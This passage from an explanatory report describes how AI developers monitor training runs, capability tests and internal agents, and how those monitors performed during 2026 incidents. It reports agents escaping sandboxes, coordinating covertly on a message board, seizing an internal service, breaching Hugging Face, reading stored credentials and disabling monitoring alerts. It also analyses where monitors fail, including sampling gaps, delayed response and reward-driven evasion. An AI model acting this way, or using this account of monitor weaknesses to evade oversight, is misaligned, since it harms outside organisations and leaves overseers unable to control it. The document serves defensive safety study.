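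Later review by staff is most useful when they can reverse the damage. They can restore a file or remove bad code once they find it, but they can't take back a published method once other people have read it. Anthropic accepts that later review is unsuitable for irreversible actions, so it has to block them beforehand.

The events of 2026 support part of each view. People noticed problems in internal use and paused a model because of them. But the attack on Hugging Face did serious damage to another company during capability tests, so an agent can do major harm before internal use begins. Internal use differs because the agent has legitimate access to the developer's own code and research, and can affect later models without breaking through any barrier.

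### Rules on internal use

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For the California law, it is the company's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework always applies to covered models OpenAI has released, but it applies to internal use only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight.

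If OpenAI considers the remaining risk acceptable, it may approve a model for further development and internal use. It records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. It also keeps a plan for detecting and investigating safety incidents, and checks whether the law requires it to report each one.

The framework addresses severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Deleted jobs and an unauthorised GitHub submission fall far short of that, although the framework does list evading a developer's controls under loss of control. It also describes a capability level at which a model could insert hidden flaws that survive expert review, which would undermine one of the main checks on internal coding agents. OpenAI calls most of its levels for loss of control exploratory and expects they may change substantially.

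Anthropic publishes risk reports under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The April report leaves out details of known weaknesses in the company's monitoring, so that future models don't learn about them from search results or training data. Employees can read the full text, and Anthropic planned to show it to some outside reviewers, who would also comment on whether the omissions were justified.

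## How a run is monitored, from log to shutdown

A monitor's warning prevents harm only if a person or a program acts on it in time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rebuilt the systems that monitor their models' runs. Before then, much of what their agents did was logged, but often nobody read the logs until the harm was done. In at least one case, staff investigated a warning and let the run continue.

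### What a run leaves behind

The harness keeps a transcript of each rollout, with the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Separately, network equipment records which addresses a sandbox contacts, and sensors on the host (the machine that runs the sandbox) record which programs start and what privileges they gain. A developer can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it produces each token.

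A model's written reasoning is the best evidence of its intent. A command that scans nearby machines could be assigned work in a hacking test, a clumsy search for a missing file or the start of an attack, and the reasoning may show which. But the reasoning may leave out some of what influenced the model. It may also describe a harmful action that the model then decided against, so alarming reasoning doesn't prove that the model did anything harmful.

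Tool calls show what the model did, regardless of what it wrote beforehand. They are hard to judge individually because a command that copies a file looks the same whether the file is the model's own work or someone else's private data.

Network and host sensors work even if the transcript is misleading, because they monitor the machines directly. For example, a firewall revealed the cryptocurrency mining during the training of Alibaba's model ROME. But these sensors reveal little about the purpose of the activity, and Alibaba's team first suspected an intruder. In August, OpenAI announced that it was adding more host sensors and deception-based tripwires. A typical tripwire is a fake password left where no legitimate task would use it, so any use is a strong sign of trouble.

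A developer needs these independent sources because transcripts aren't always accurate. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though OpenAI says the logs its monitors read were unaffected.

### One rollout under review

OpenAI outlined its new monitoring system in August 2026 and described it in more detail in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026. The system passes a suspicious run through a series of increasingly thorough and expensive reviewers.

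Suppose a model in a capability test has to repair a program but can't install a library the program needs. After several failed attempts, it writes that another machine might have a copy, then runs a command that scans the internal network.

The first reviewer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that look for patterns in the model's activations. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

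score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations, and the developer chooses the weights w and the constant b so that known examples of bad behaviour score high and ordinary work scores low. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system passes the run on. Calculating the score takes very little computation compared with running the model, so OpenAI can apply its probes to every token the model produces.

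OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. It also passes on a random 5% of the unflagged activity for a second look. If the probes missed 100 suspicious passages, about five would still be checked, and OpenAI could use them to learn what the probes were missing.

The next reviewer is a language model that checks the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool calls for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate the test. In the example, it would read the plan to search other machines alongside the command that carried it out.

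If this model finds the activity suspicious, an investigating agent takes over. It can look up the purpose of the test, which matters because a hacking test might involve scanning a network, but repairing a program should not. NDTV Profit reports that the agent can also read earlier parts of a long run that no longer fit in the model's working memory, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for events that may require someone to step in, such as an escape from a sandbox. OpenAI lists one more stage of automated investigation before the human response.

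OpenAI now uses the language model, without the probes, to monitor frontier RL runs and internal use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. The language model checks these runs at the end of each turn (the work between an instruction and the agent's reply) and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. A turn can last hours, so an agent could do a lot before the first check. OpenAI is therefore moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

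### The decision to stop

OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. The response depends on severity. If the activity probably violates a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They then have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule makes pausing the default when the evidence is unclear. Without it, a responder who unnecessarily stops an expensive run has to explain an obvious mistake, while the harm from letting a bad run continue may not appear for weeks.

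In the example, the investigating agent might conclude that the model had scanned the network but not entered another machine. Staff could then treat the case as less serious and correct the faulty task. If the model had entered another machine, they would have to pause the run unless they could show that the model was allowed to do so.

At OpenAI, responders who are paged can end an experiment themselves. In August, OpenAI was building a mechanism to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page, and tools to stop every run of a particular test or type of agent across the company. For RL, it was setting severity thresholds to decide whether a problem must be contained immediately, corrected during the run, or corrected before the next one.

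With a check every 30 minutes, 30 minutes to alert staff and 30 minutes for them to decide, an action could be 90 minutes old before anyone pauses the run, even if everything goes to plan. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents took 78 minutes to get from their first request on Hugging Face to their second relay there, so a response that used all the time allowed would have come after the second relay.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

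Anthropic addressed this delay with a classifier that checks each tool call before the harness runs it. If the model seems to be aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly obtaining internet access, the classifier blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic first deployed the classifier for capability tests, then built a version for RL that was modified to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

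To block an action, the classifier has to classify it quickly, before anyone knows what it would lead to, and a false alarm ends a legitimate run. The classifier also acts only on the kinds of behaviour it can recognise. It might miss a model misusing internet access it is supposed to have, because the connection itself is expected.

OpenAI's products have a comparable safeguard, the second model that reviews risky tool calls. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every rollout it tried. But the agents did not face this safeguard in July. If they had, they might have looked for a way around it, as they did with other obstacles.

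Offline review happens after the action, so it can use more context and slower methods. In March, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents this way. GPT-5.4 Thinking read each session after it ended and sent suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

In April, Anthropic's offline system for internal use had two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. The first read only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and covered all of this output from the most common harnesses. The second also read the prompts, which help show whether the user had asked for an action. It checked everything the first monitor flagged, plus a sample of the traffic. The second monitor flagged roughly 1% of exchanges, and Anthropic automatically filtered out about 95% of those, leaving about five in every 10,000. Another program summarised the most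 worrying cases for researchers.

Offline review can't stop the first harmful action, so it also matters whether the model would do it again. Anthropic argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack more than once, which would give reviewers several chances to notice. If a model has n good opportunities and attacks on each one independently with probability p, the chance of exactly one attack is

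P(exactly one) = n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that the model attacks exactly once in n opportunities is highest when p, its probability of attacking at each opportunity, is 1/n. With ten opportunities and p = 0.1, that chance is about 39%, so even then the model is more likely to attack either never or at least twice.

But this calculation combines two very different outcomes. In the same example, the model has a 35% chance of never attacking and only a 26% chance of attacking at least twice. If it attacks at all, there is about a 60% chance that it does so just once. At p = 0.3, a model that attacks at all has about an 88% chance of attacking more than once. Offline review therefore works well against a model that misbehaves often, but it gives much less protection against one that rarely does, particularly if a single attack would do permanent damage.

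### Which stages the monitors cover

The table shows the coverage the two companies had described by the end of August 2026.

| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Required for all runs with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Real-time classifier in higher-risk environments; a separate system for monitoring training |
| Capability tests | Same requirement as for RL | Real-time classifier on internal hacking tests; outside testers must run their own monitors |
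| Internal use | Required for all use of Astra with tools; also covers most coding agents | Screening of actions on the main internal platform; later review of most other agent use |

By late October, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to cover all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of any model it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

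In April, Anthropic acknowledged that its RL monitors might not reliably catch rare incidents like those it had seen in internal use. Its offline monitoring system for internal use did not cover RL or most capability tests. Anthropic's coverage was still incomplete at the end of August, when some high-risk RL environments needed an updated version of the classifier.

Even runs that no monitor covers may leave a usable record. In April, Anthropic was logging every RL rollout and most test runs, so its staff could search them later, as they did in July with 141,006 test runs. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to the company to ask which period, models and kinds of tests those runs covered, and whether the three incidents found in them were the only ones. A later search can find only what is in the records searched, and the July search missed the fourth incident.

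### The warnings of May to July 2026

OpenAI made its new rules in response to a series of warnings it received before learning of its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. The table lists each warning with the company's response.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no pause |
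| 27 June | A security tool detects a scan of the research network | Responders trace it to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The package service breaks down, and an alert follows on 5 July | OpenAI takes the service offline, rebuilds it and resumes hacking tests |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual activity involving the package service's access roles | Responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
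| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside the company | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, blocks the hacking test and cuts off outbound network access |

The alert of 27 June is the clearest failure to act. The responders correctly identified the test behind the scan and worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The agents had gained administrator access to the service only the day before, and did not run their own code on it until 29 June. Stopping the test on the 27th could have kept the agents from tightening their control over the service, and perhaps prevented the breakdown a week later.

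Stopping this run might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI started new tests on 7 July and the agents in them used a different flaw to reach the internet. To prevent it, the alert would have had to lead to a broader change, such as removing the package service or switching on monitors for hacking tests.

On 5 July, responders found an administrator account that agents had created and other signs that the agents controlled the service. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, preserved the service's storage as evidence, and reported the flaw to the software's developer. This would have been a reasonable response to a break-in by an outsider, who would have lost access, but the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company launched more of them two days later. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board, although the responders to the June alert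 had identified it eight days earlier.

From 8 to 13 July, the main failure was in detection. Agents reached an outside website shortly after midnight on the 8th and were inside Hugging Face's systems by the 11th. OpenAI describes no alert during those days, and it was not monitoring the transcripts of these tests. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

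The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some belonging to the sensors of OpenAI's security tool. This shows that network and host sensors need protection too, because an intruder with enough access may be able to interfere with them.

OpenAI could link this activity to Hugging Face only by comparing evidence with that company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI's responders found, because its own investigation showed that an attacker had taken them. It had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server. Each company had seen part of the attack, but neither had recognised it from its own records.

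### Why staff did not act sooner

The security alerts came from tools that monitored OpenAI's infrastructure rather than the agents' transcripts. They showed that something unusual was happening but gave little indication of why. A network scan during a hacking test is easy to dismiss as part of the test. A monitor that also read the agents' reasoning could have shown that the agents had identified their actions as outside the test.

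Better detection alone would not have been enough, because people knew about the message board in May and June. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says such behaviour did not always fit its existing categories of safety or security incidents. The May notes involved no break-in, so a security team might see no reason to intervene, and researchers might regard them as a curiosity.

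Anthropic's procedure in April might not have done better. Its staff used the company's Slack to report strange behaviour, then decided how much effort to spend investigating it. Anthropic said it was less likely to investigate failures that were rare and had no clear path to a major incident. A few agents asking one another for a missing file would probably have met both conditions. The company had not evaluated how well these investigations catch misaligned behaviour.

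OpenAI is now writing a protocol that specifies which behaviours staff must escalate. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, so staff would have to escalate the notes even without a break-in. The protocol will also set out who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart.

If OpenAI's system had given an ambiguous security alert its highest priority, the August rule would have helped on 27 June. The responders had established that the activity was real, so they could not have cleared it as a false alarm. Under the same assumption, the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33 on 19 July, two hours before the agents read the stored credentials.

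Stopping a model completely takes longer than stopping one test, and requires the developer to know every place where a copy is running. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down. Six days later, OpenAI found another checkpoint from the family still handling a small amount of traffic.

### How the new monitoring has performed

OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from July. In August it reported that the system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives the later result, which was an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

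These times suggest that the replay dates the escape from a fairly late point. Agents had first reached an outside website 76 hours before Hugging Face's systems disclosed internal information to them, so an alert 30 minutes after that contact would have come more than three days before the breach. The 30-hour figure fits better with the night of 9 July, when one agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox and then reached the internet. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying the warning would have given staff time to step in "well before our models were able to access external services", which can't apply to the first contact on 8 July.

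The replay is also an easier test than a new incident, because OpenAI built the system after studying this one. It shows only when an alert would have gone out, not whether staff would have acted on it, and in June staff had an alert and did not stop the run.

The escape of 20 September was a more realistic test, because nobody knew in advance what the agent would do. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes of the agent using the address lookup service to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to Business Today, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. The response was much faster than in July, but it came after the agent had made contact with an outside system.

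OpenAI's kill switch failed, however, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A fast alert is of limited use if responders then have to find another way to stop the run, because an agent that works in seconds can do a lot in the meantime. Developers can test shutdown by regularly stopping harmless runs and measuring how long the last process takes to end.

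Agents can also interfere with the monitoring system. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened or switched off some of the system's alerts (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour and was investigating whether its models tend to avoid monitoring more generally.

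## How much automated review can catch among millions of runs

Even a monitor that no agent tampers with misses some bad runs and flags some harmless ones. Because serious misbehaviour is rare, harmless runs can account for nearly all the flags.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Consider a hypothetical developer that monitors 10 million rollouts, 100 of which are bad. The monitor's recall is 95%, so it flags 95 of the bad rollouts and misses 5. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. The share of flags that are real is

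(recall × bad rollouts) / (recall × bad rollouts + false-positive rate × harmless rollouts) = 95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

The monitor wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless rollouts, but fewer than one in 100 of its flags are correct, because there are about 100,000 harmless rollouts for every bad one. If 10,000 rollouts were bad instead of 100, nearly half of its flags would be correct.

At ten minutes per flag, one person would need about 42 working weeks to read them all, so developers add a second stage of automated review. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones:

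| | Bad rollouts | Harmless rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Kept by the second stage | about 86 | about 100 |

The remaining 186 or so flags take about 31 hours to read, and nearly half are correct. But the whole system misses about 14 bad rollouts instead of 5. Anthropic's internal review probably missed the two mass deletions this way, since the first stage had flagged both.

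A second stage this good usually needs information that the first one lacked. If it uses a similar model to read the same text, it will tend to repeat the first stage's mistakes. If it removed only 90% of the false alarms, about 1,000 would remain, and only 8% of the flags that reached people would be real. NDTV Profit reports that, for sensitive workloads, OpenAI's last automated stage compares the agent's transcript with network logs, system data and information from earlier incidents. If a transcript suggested that an agent had reached an outside server, for example, this stage could check the network log for the connection.

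### What a random sample can find

A developer can save effort by reviewing only a random sample of runs. If it reviews a share s of them, and k runs contain a certain behaviour, its chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − s)^k

The sample misses each of the k runs with probability 1 − s, so it misses all of them with probability (1 − s)^k. The table gives the result for several sampling rates, assuming the reviewer recognises the behaviour whenever it appears.

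| Runs with the behaviour | 0.2% reviewed | 1% reviewed | 5% reviewed | 25% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| 50 | 10% | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Reviewing a sample of runs works well for catching habits. If RL strengthens a habit, it may appear in thousands of runs, and even a small sample will almost certainly include some of them. It doesn't matter much which ones, since any of them would alert the developer to the problem.

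A single run can do serious harm, and reviewing a small random sample will probably miss a rare act. Anthropic's first search of its tests found that models had broken into outside organisations in six of 141,006 runs. If the company had reviewed a random 1% of the runs instead of searching them all, it would have had about a 6% chance of finding any of the six.

A clean sample can also leave many bad rollouts undetected. Suppose the hypothetical developer reviews 100,000 of its 10 million rollouts and finds nothing wrong. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad rollouts is below about 3 in 100,000. That still allows for up to 300 bad rollouts among the 10 million, three times as many as in the example.

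Developers have used three of these rates: 0.2%, 5% and 25%. In April, Anthropic's fuller monitor sampled 25% or 0.2% of internal exchanges, depending on the harness. A run can contain many exchanges, so the chance of sampling some part of a long run is higher than either rate. OpenAI randomly checks 5% of the activity that its probes did not flag, because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If the probes missed the same new behaviour in 50 runs, the sample would probably include at least one of them, but a single missed event would have only a 1 in 20 chance of being included.

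If the reviewer has a recall of r, s in the formula becomes s × r. With a 1% sample and a recall of 30%, the chance of finding a behaviour present in 50 runs falls from 39% to about 14%.

### Agents that work together

These calculations assume that runs are separate and that a reviewer can judge each one on its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were communicating with each other, so their runs were not separate and not easy to understand individually.

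Of 30 agents METR chose at random from the message board, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them on. They also developed conventions for claiming, pausing or vetoing work. Someone reading one agent's transcript might see a small experiment whose purpose is clear only from several other agents' messages. A monitor could correctly rate each experiment as a minor problem and still miss the attack that the experiments together made possible.

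Agents that communicate can also spread a behaviour during a test. When the first agent posted on the board, a random 1% sample would have had a 1% chance of including it. Three hours later, 53 agents were on the board, and the sample would have had about a 41% chance of including at least one. By the time 1,200 had taken part, the sample would almost certainly have included some of them, but many had already joined the attack. A developer that reviewed its sample a week later would easily find the behaviour, but only after the harm was done.

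Reviewers therefore need a way to connect runs. Comparing every run with every other isn't feasible, because 10 million runs form about 50 trillion pairs. Reviewers can instead group runs that contacted the same service, read the same file or used the same unusual name. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's automated reviewers now compare reports from different cases to look for serious failures and recurring patterns. This should help when reviewers have already flagged several runs, but not when each part of a joint effort looks too harmless to report.

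### The cost of reading everything

A monitor that is itself a language model has to process the text the agent generates. The extra cost, as a share of the cost of running the agent, is roughly

share of tokens read × number of times the monitor reads each one × cost of reading a token relative to generating one

Running a monitor about as capable as the agent can double the cost, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a roundup of research papers. Activation probes add almost no cost, so developers can save a lot by using them to select what a larger model reads.

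In a hypothetical example, probes flag 10% of the text, and a monitor reads the flagged text and a random 5% of the rest, at the same cost per token as the agent. This adds 14.5% to the cost of running the agent. An investigating agent that spends ten times as much per token on the most suspicious 0.5% of the text adds another 5%, for a total of 19.5%.

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, with large differences between workloads. If total computing power is fixed, that overhead means about 17% fewer runs. The estimate is for a system that used probes as its first stage. OpenAI later skipped the probes and went straight to the language model for its frontier RL runs and internal coding agents, so their overhead may be different.

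Long runs take even more computation to monitor if each check needs the earlier context. A monitor that checks a run 20 times, rereading everything from the beginning each time, processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 segments instead of 20, unless the software can reuse the earlier computation. A monitor that reads only the latest segment avoids this extra work but may miss a plan that began hours before.

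Detailed investigation is far more expensive. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits to analyse around 1,300 transcripts and their accompanying messages, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, investigating 10 million rollouts would cost about $3 billion. Most training rollouts are presumably much shorter than those transcripts, but a developer could still investigate only a tiny fraction of its runs this thoroughly.

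### How quickly review has to work

A correct flag prevents harm only if

time until the check + time to alert staff + time to stop the run < time until the harm

With a check every 30 minutes, an action waits 15 minutes on average before a monitor reads it. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's high-priority security alerts typically reach staff within another 15 minutes. If staff then take the full half hour they have to decide, the run stops about an hour after the action. Some critical alerts now pause the workload automatically, which removes the half-hour wait for a decision.

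Whether an hour is fast enough depends on the harm. In July the agents took most of 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several clusters, so a pause after one hour could have prevented much of the damage. But a message to an outside system arrives in less than a second, and in the September escape, the model had made contact before OpenAI's monitor flagged it. If the harm is a single action, the developer has to block that action.

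Slow attacks also give the monitor more chances. Over 13 hours, there are 26 half-hourly checks. If each had a 10% chance of detecting the attack, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would detect it would be about 94%. The true figure would be lower, because a monitor that fails to recognise an activity in one check will often fail again half an hour later. A detection in the thirteenth hour would also come too late to be of much use.

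### How monitors perform on a benchmark

The recall and false-positive rates used so far were invented. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for 22 language models (12 proprietary and 10 openly available), most of them fairly cheap. The test contains 1,505 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer contains misbehaviour and the other is a harmless response to the same request. Each model, acting as the monitor, reads one answer at a time and decides whether it contains misbehaviour.

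The pairs fall into three groups. Some answers break safety rules or permissions, for example with insecure code. Others follow a misleading hint in the prompt instead of reasoning about the question. Answers in the third group, specification gaming, exploit a weakness in how the task is scored, much like reward hacking. In one example, the prompt asks for a memo with three academic references, provides no sources and mentions that nobody will check whether the references exist. The misbehaving answer invents the references.

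Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. The models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two error rates. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed the least misbehaviour but flagged more harmless answers than the most cautious models. Grok-4-Fast and GLM-4.7 balanced the two error rates better than most.

When the researchers asked monitors to quote evidence for each accusation, they missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms about them. The same request made little difference for answers that followed a misleading hint, perhaps because no single sentence in such an answer proves what went wrong.

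The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 153,581 examples of the first two kinds of misbehaviour. The share of insecure code it missed in the test fell from 59% to zero. But the share it missed of specification gaming in programming tasks, which it had not trained on, rose from 49% to 70%. Yang and colleagues conclude that such training generalises poorly to unfamiliar and more strategic misbehaviour.

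This result looks a little less bad because training also reduced false alarms. On the same programming tasks, the untrained model flagged 51% of the bad answers and 35% of the good ones, a difference of 16 percentage points. The trained model flagged 30% of the bad answers and 7% of the good ones, a difference of 23 points. Training therefore made the model more reluctant to flag anything, but not worse at telling good answers from bad. It still missed 70% of the bad answers, and a monitor with that miss rate on an unfamiliar behaviour offers little protection against it.

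Half of the benchmark's answers are bad, which makes its false-alarm rates look more tolerable than they would be in practice. In the example with 10 million rollouts, a rate of 7% would produce about 700,000 false alarms. But developers use much stronger monitors, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic used for its internal review in April. The benchmark also consists mainly of answers up to a few thousand tokens long, not of agents' work over many hours. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI's or Anthropic's monitors miss. The trade-off and the weak transfer are more likely to apply to those monitors, since both companies have to set thresholds and train or instruct their monitors with examples they already know.

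### What outsiders can learn about the companies' monitors

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examined what developers publish about their after-the-fact review of internal agents. It found such information only from Anthropic and OpenAI, and concluded that outsiders can't use it to judge how well the review works overall.

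Developers can't measure recall on ordinary traffic, because they don't know which bad runs they have missed. Instead, they construct transcripts containing the kind of harm a misaligned model might do, called synthetic attacks, and count how many the monitor flags. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports this figure but not how many of the attacks the later filters pass on to a person. In the example with two stages, this would mean publishing the 95% but not the 86%.

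OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases, because the monitor could still miss all the subtle ones.

GovAI recommends that companies report what share of model output they monitor in each kind of use, what share of synthetic attacks reach human review, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. Multiplying the first three gives the share of all attacks that the system catches. If monitors cover 90% of runs, flag 95% of the attacks in them and pass 90% of those flags to reviewers, who escalate 90% of the attacks they see, the system catches only about 69% of all attacks.

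The study also recommends making synthetic attacks resemble real ones, which is probably its hardest recommendation to satisfy. Nobody has a collection of real attacks by highly capable misaligned models to compare them with, and the incidents of 2026 show only the behaviour that somebody noticed. The number of synthetic attacks also affects how precisely recall can be measured. If a monitor catches 95 out of 100, its true recall on attacks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

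### OpenAI's replay of the July attack

In a different kind of test, OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, and its new monitors raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point at which the breach had occurred.

The result is plausible for this incident because the agents wrote openly that Hugging Face was outside their task, hundreds of them took part, and no misalignment monitor was running. A much weaker monitor might also have flagged them, so much of the improvement could come from running any monitor at all.

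The replay is weaker evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI designed the system with this one in mind. The timing of the alert also doesn't show how often the system raises false alarms. A monitor that paged staff during every hacking test would have given an even earlier warning, but staff would soon have learned to ignore it. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and no independent validation has been published.

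A fairer test would fix the monitor's settings in advance, then run it on incidents its designers had never seen, mixed with many harmless hacking tests. The September escape comes closest to such a test, and the monitor caught it. But OpenAI's figures would not include an escape that both the monitors and the staff missed.

### What people can add by reading transcripts

METR and Redwood Research couldn't read everything either when they investigated the July attack. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. If each had read for ten hours a day, they would have had about eight minutes for each of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They delegated much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents".

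One of METR's AI classifiers was so poor at telling attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that the investigators merged the two categories. They also assumed at first that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of one of the agents' projects. They learned that it was an agent's name only during their third visit, more than two weeks after the first began.

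The data was also missing a small part of the agents' communication. The analysis included only agents that had used the message board at some point, so it can't show how many other agents misbehaved alone. METR's main findings rest on many messages and are unlikely to depend on a few misread transcripts. Its percentages, such as the share of agents that joined for a particular reason, are less certain.

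People can't read enough rollouts to replace automated review. At ten minutes each, reading 10 million rollouts would take more than 900 years of full-time work. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) argued that manual monitoring of agents "almost certainly won't scale", and gave the example of a person trying to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer.

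Reading rollouts at random is also a poor way to find rare bad acts that the monitors miss. In the two-stage example, about 14 bad rollouts remain among the nearly 10 million that never reach a person. Someone who read 1,000 of these at random would have about a 0.14% chance of finding one. Synthetic attacks are more useful for measuring how often a monitor misses rare acts. Random reading is better for discovering common behaviour that nobody has set the monitor to detect, such as a new habit of leaving notes for other agents.

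People can also review the tasks instead of the runs. There are far fewer tasks, and correcting one affects every attempt at it. ExploitGym, for instance, had 898 tasks, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now recommends reviewing training datasets by hand as well as with AI agents.

### Safety cases for training

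That recommendation is part of a broader proposal. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them.

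OpenAI applies the idea of safety cases to training, before the system is finished. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times before installing it, but an RL run changes the model that the safety case describes, so earlier tests may no longer apply.

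According to the Indian Express, the guidelines ask for live monitoring with high recall, alerts to a person on call, and automatic pauses before a run does harm. Developers should also store transcripts where nobody can alter them later, such as in write-once storage. This would make later investigations more reliable, although it wouldn't make a monitor more likely to recognise misbehaviour.

A convincing case would have to specify which runs the monitors cover, as well as show high recall on those runs. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest, frontier RL runs and internal use, but the attack came from capability tests. A single overall percentage could also be misleading. If a developer monitors 99% of its 10 million rollouts, 100,000 remain unmonitored, and it matters a lot whether those are mathematics problems or hacking exercises.

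For the runs it covers, the case would need to give the recall of the whole system, including later filters and human reviewers, and describe the synthetic attacks used to measure it. It would also need to compare the time needed to stop a run with the shortest time in which the model could do serious harm, explain how reviewers would recognise an effort spread over many runs, and show that there are enough staff to handle the false alarms.

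The argument should also hold if one of its assumptions is wrong. OpenAI's safety case for the training run that escaped on 20 September wrongly assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The monitor didn't depend on that assumption, so it could still detect the escape. If a safety case uses a strong sandbox to justify light monitoring, a single flaw in the sandbox can defeat both protections.

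The September guidelines cover RL training but not the use of models inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a wider process, in which a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI now monitors all internal use that involves tools, and most other internal and external use of its frontier models. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

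## What happens when the monitor's verdict affects the reward

If a monitor's verdicts affect the reward, a model can earn a higher score by evading the monitor as well as by behaving better. A monitor that works well at the start of a training run may therefore work much less well by the end.

Anthropic saw a mild version of this problem in early 2026, while training Mythos Preview. The company had added a reward to encourage honesty, and the model kept gaming it by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

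### A penalty for being flagged

The simplest way to use a monitor in training is to subtract a penalty whenever it flags a rollout:

reward = task score − λ × flag

Here flag is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the model misbehaves in a share p of its attempts and the monitor has recall r, then, leaving out false alarms,

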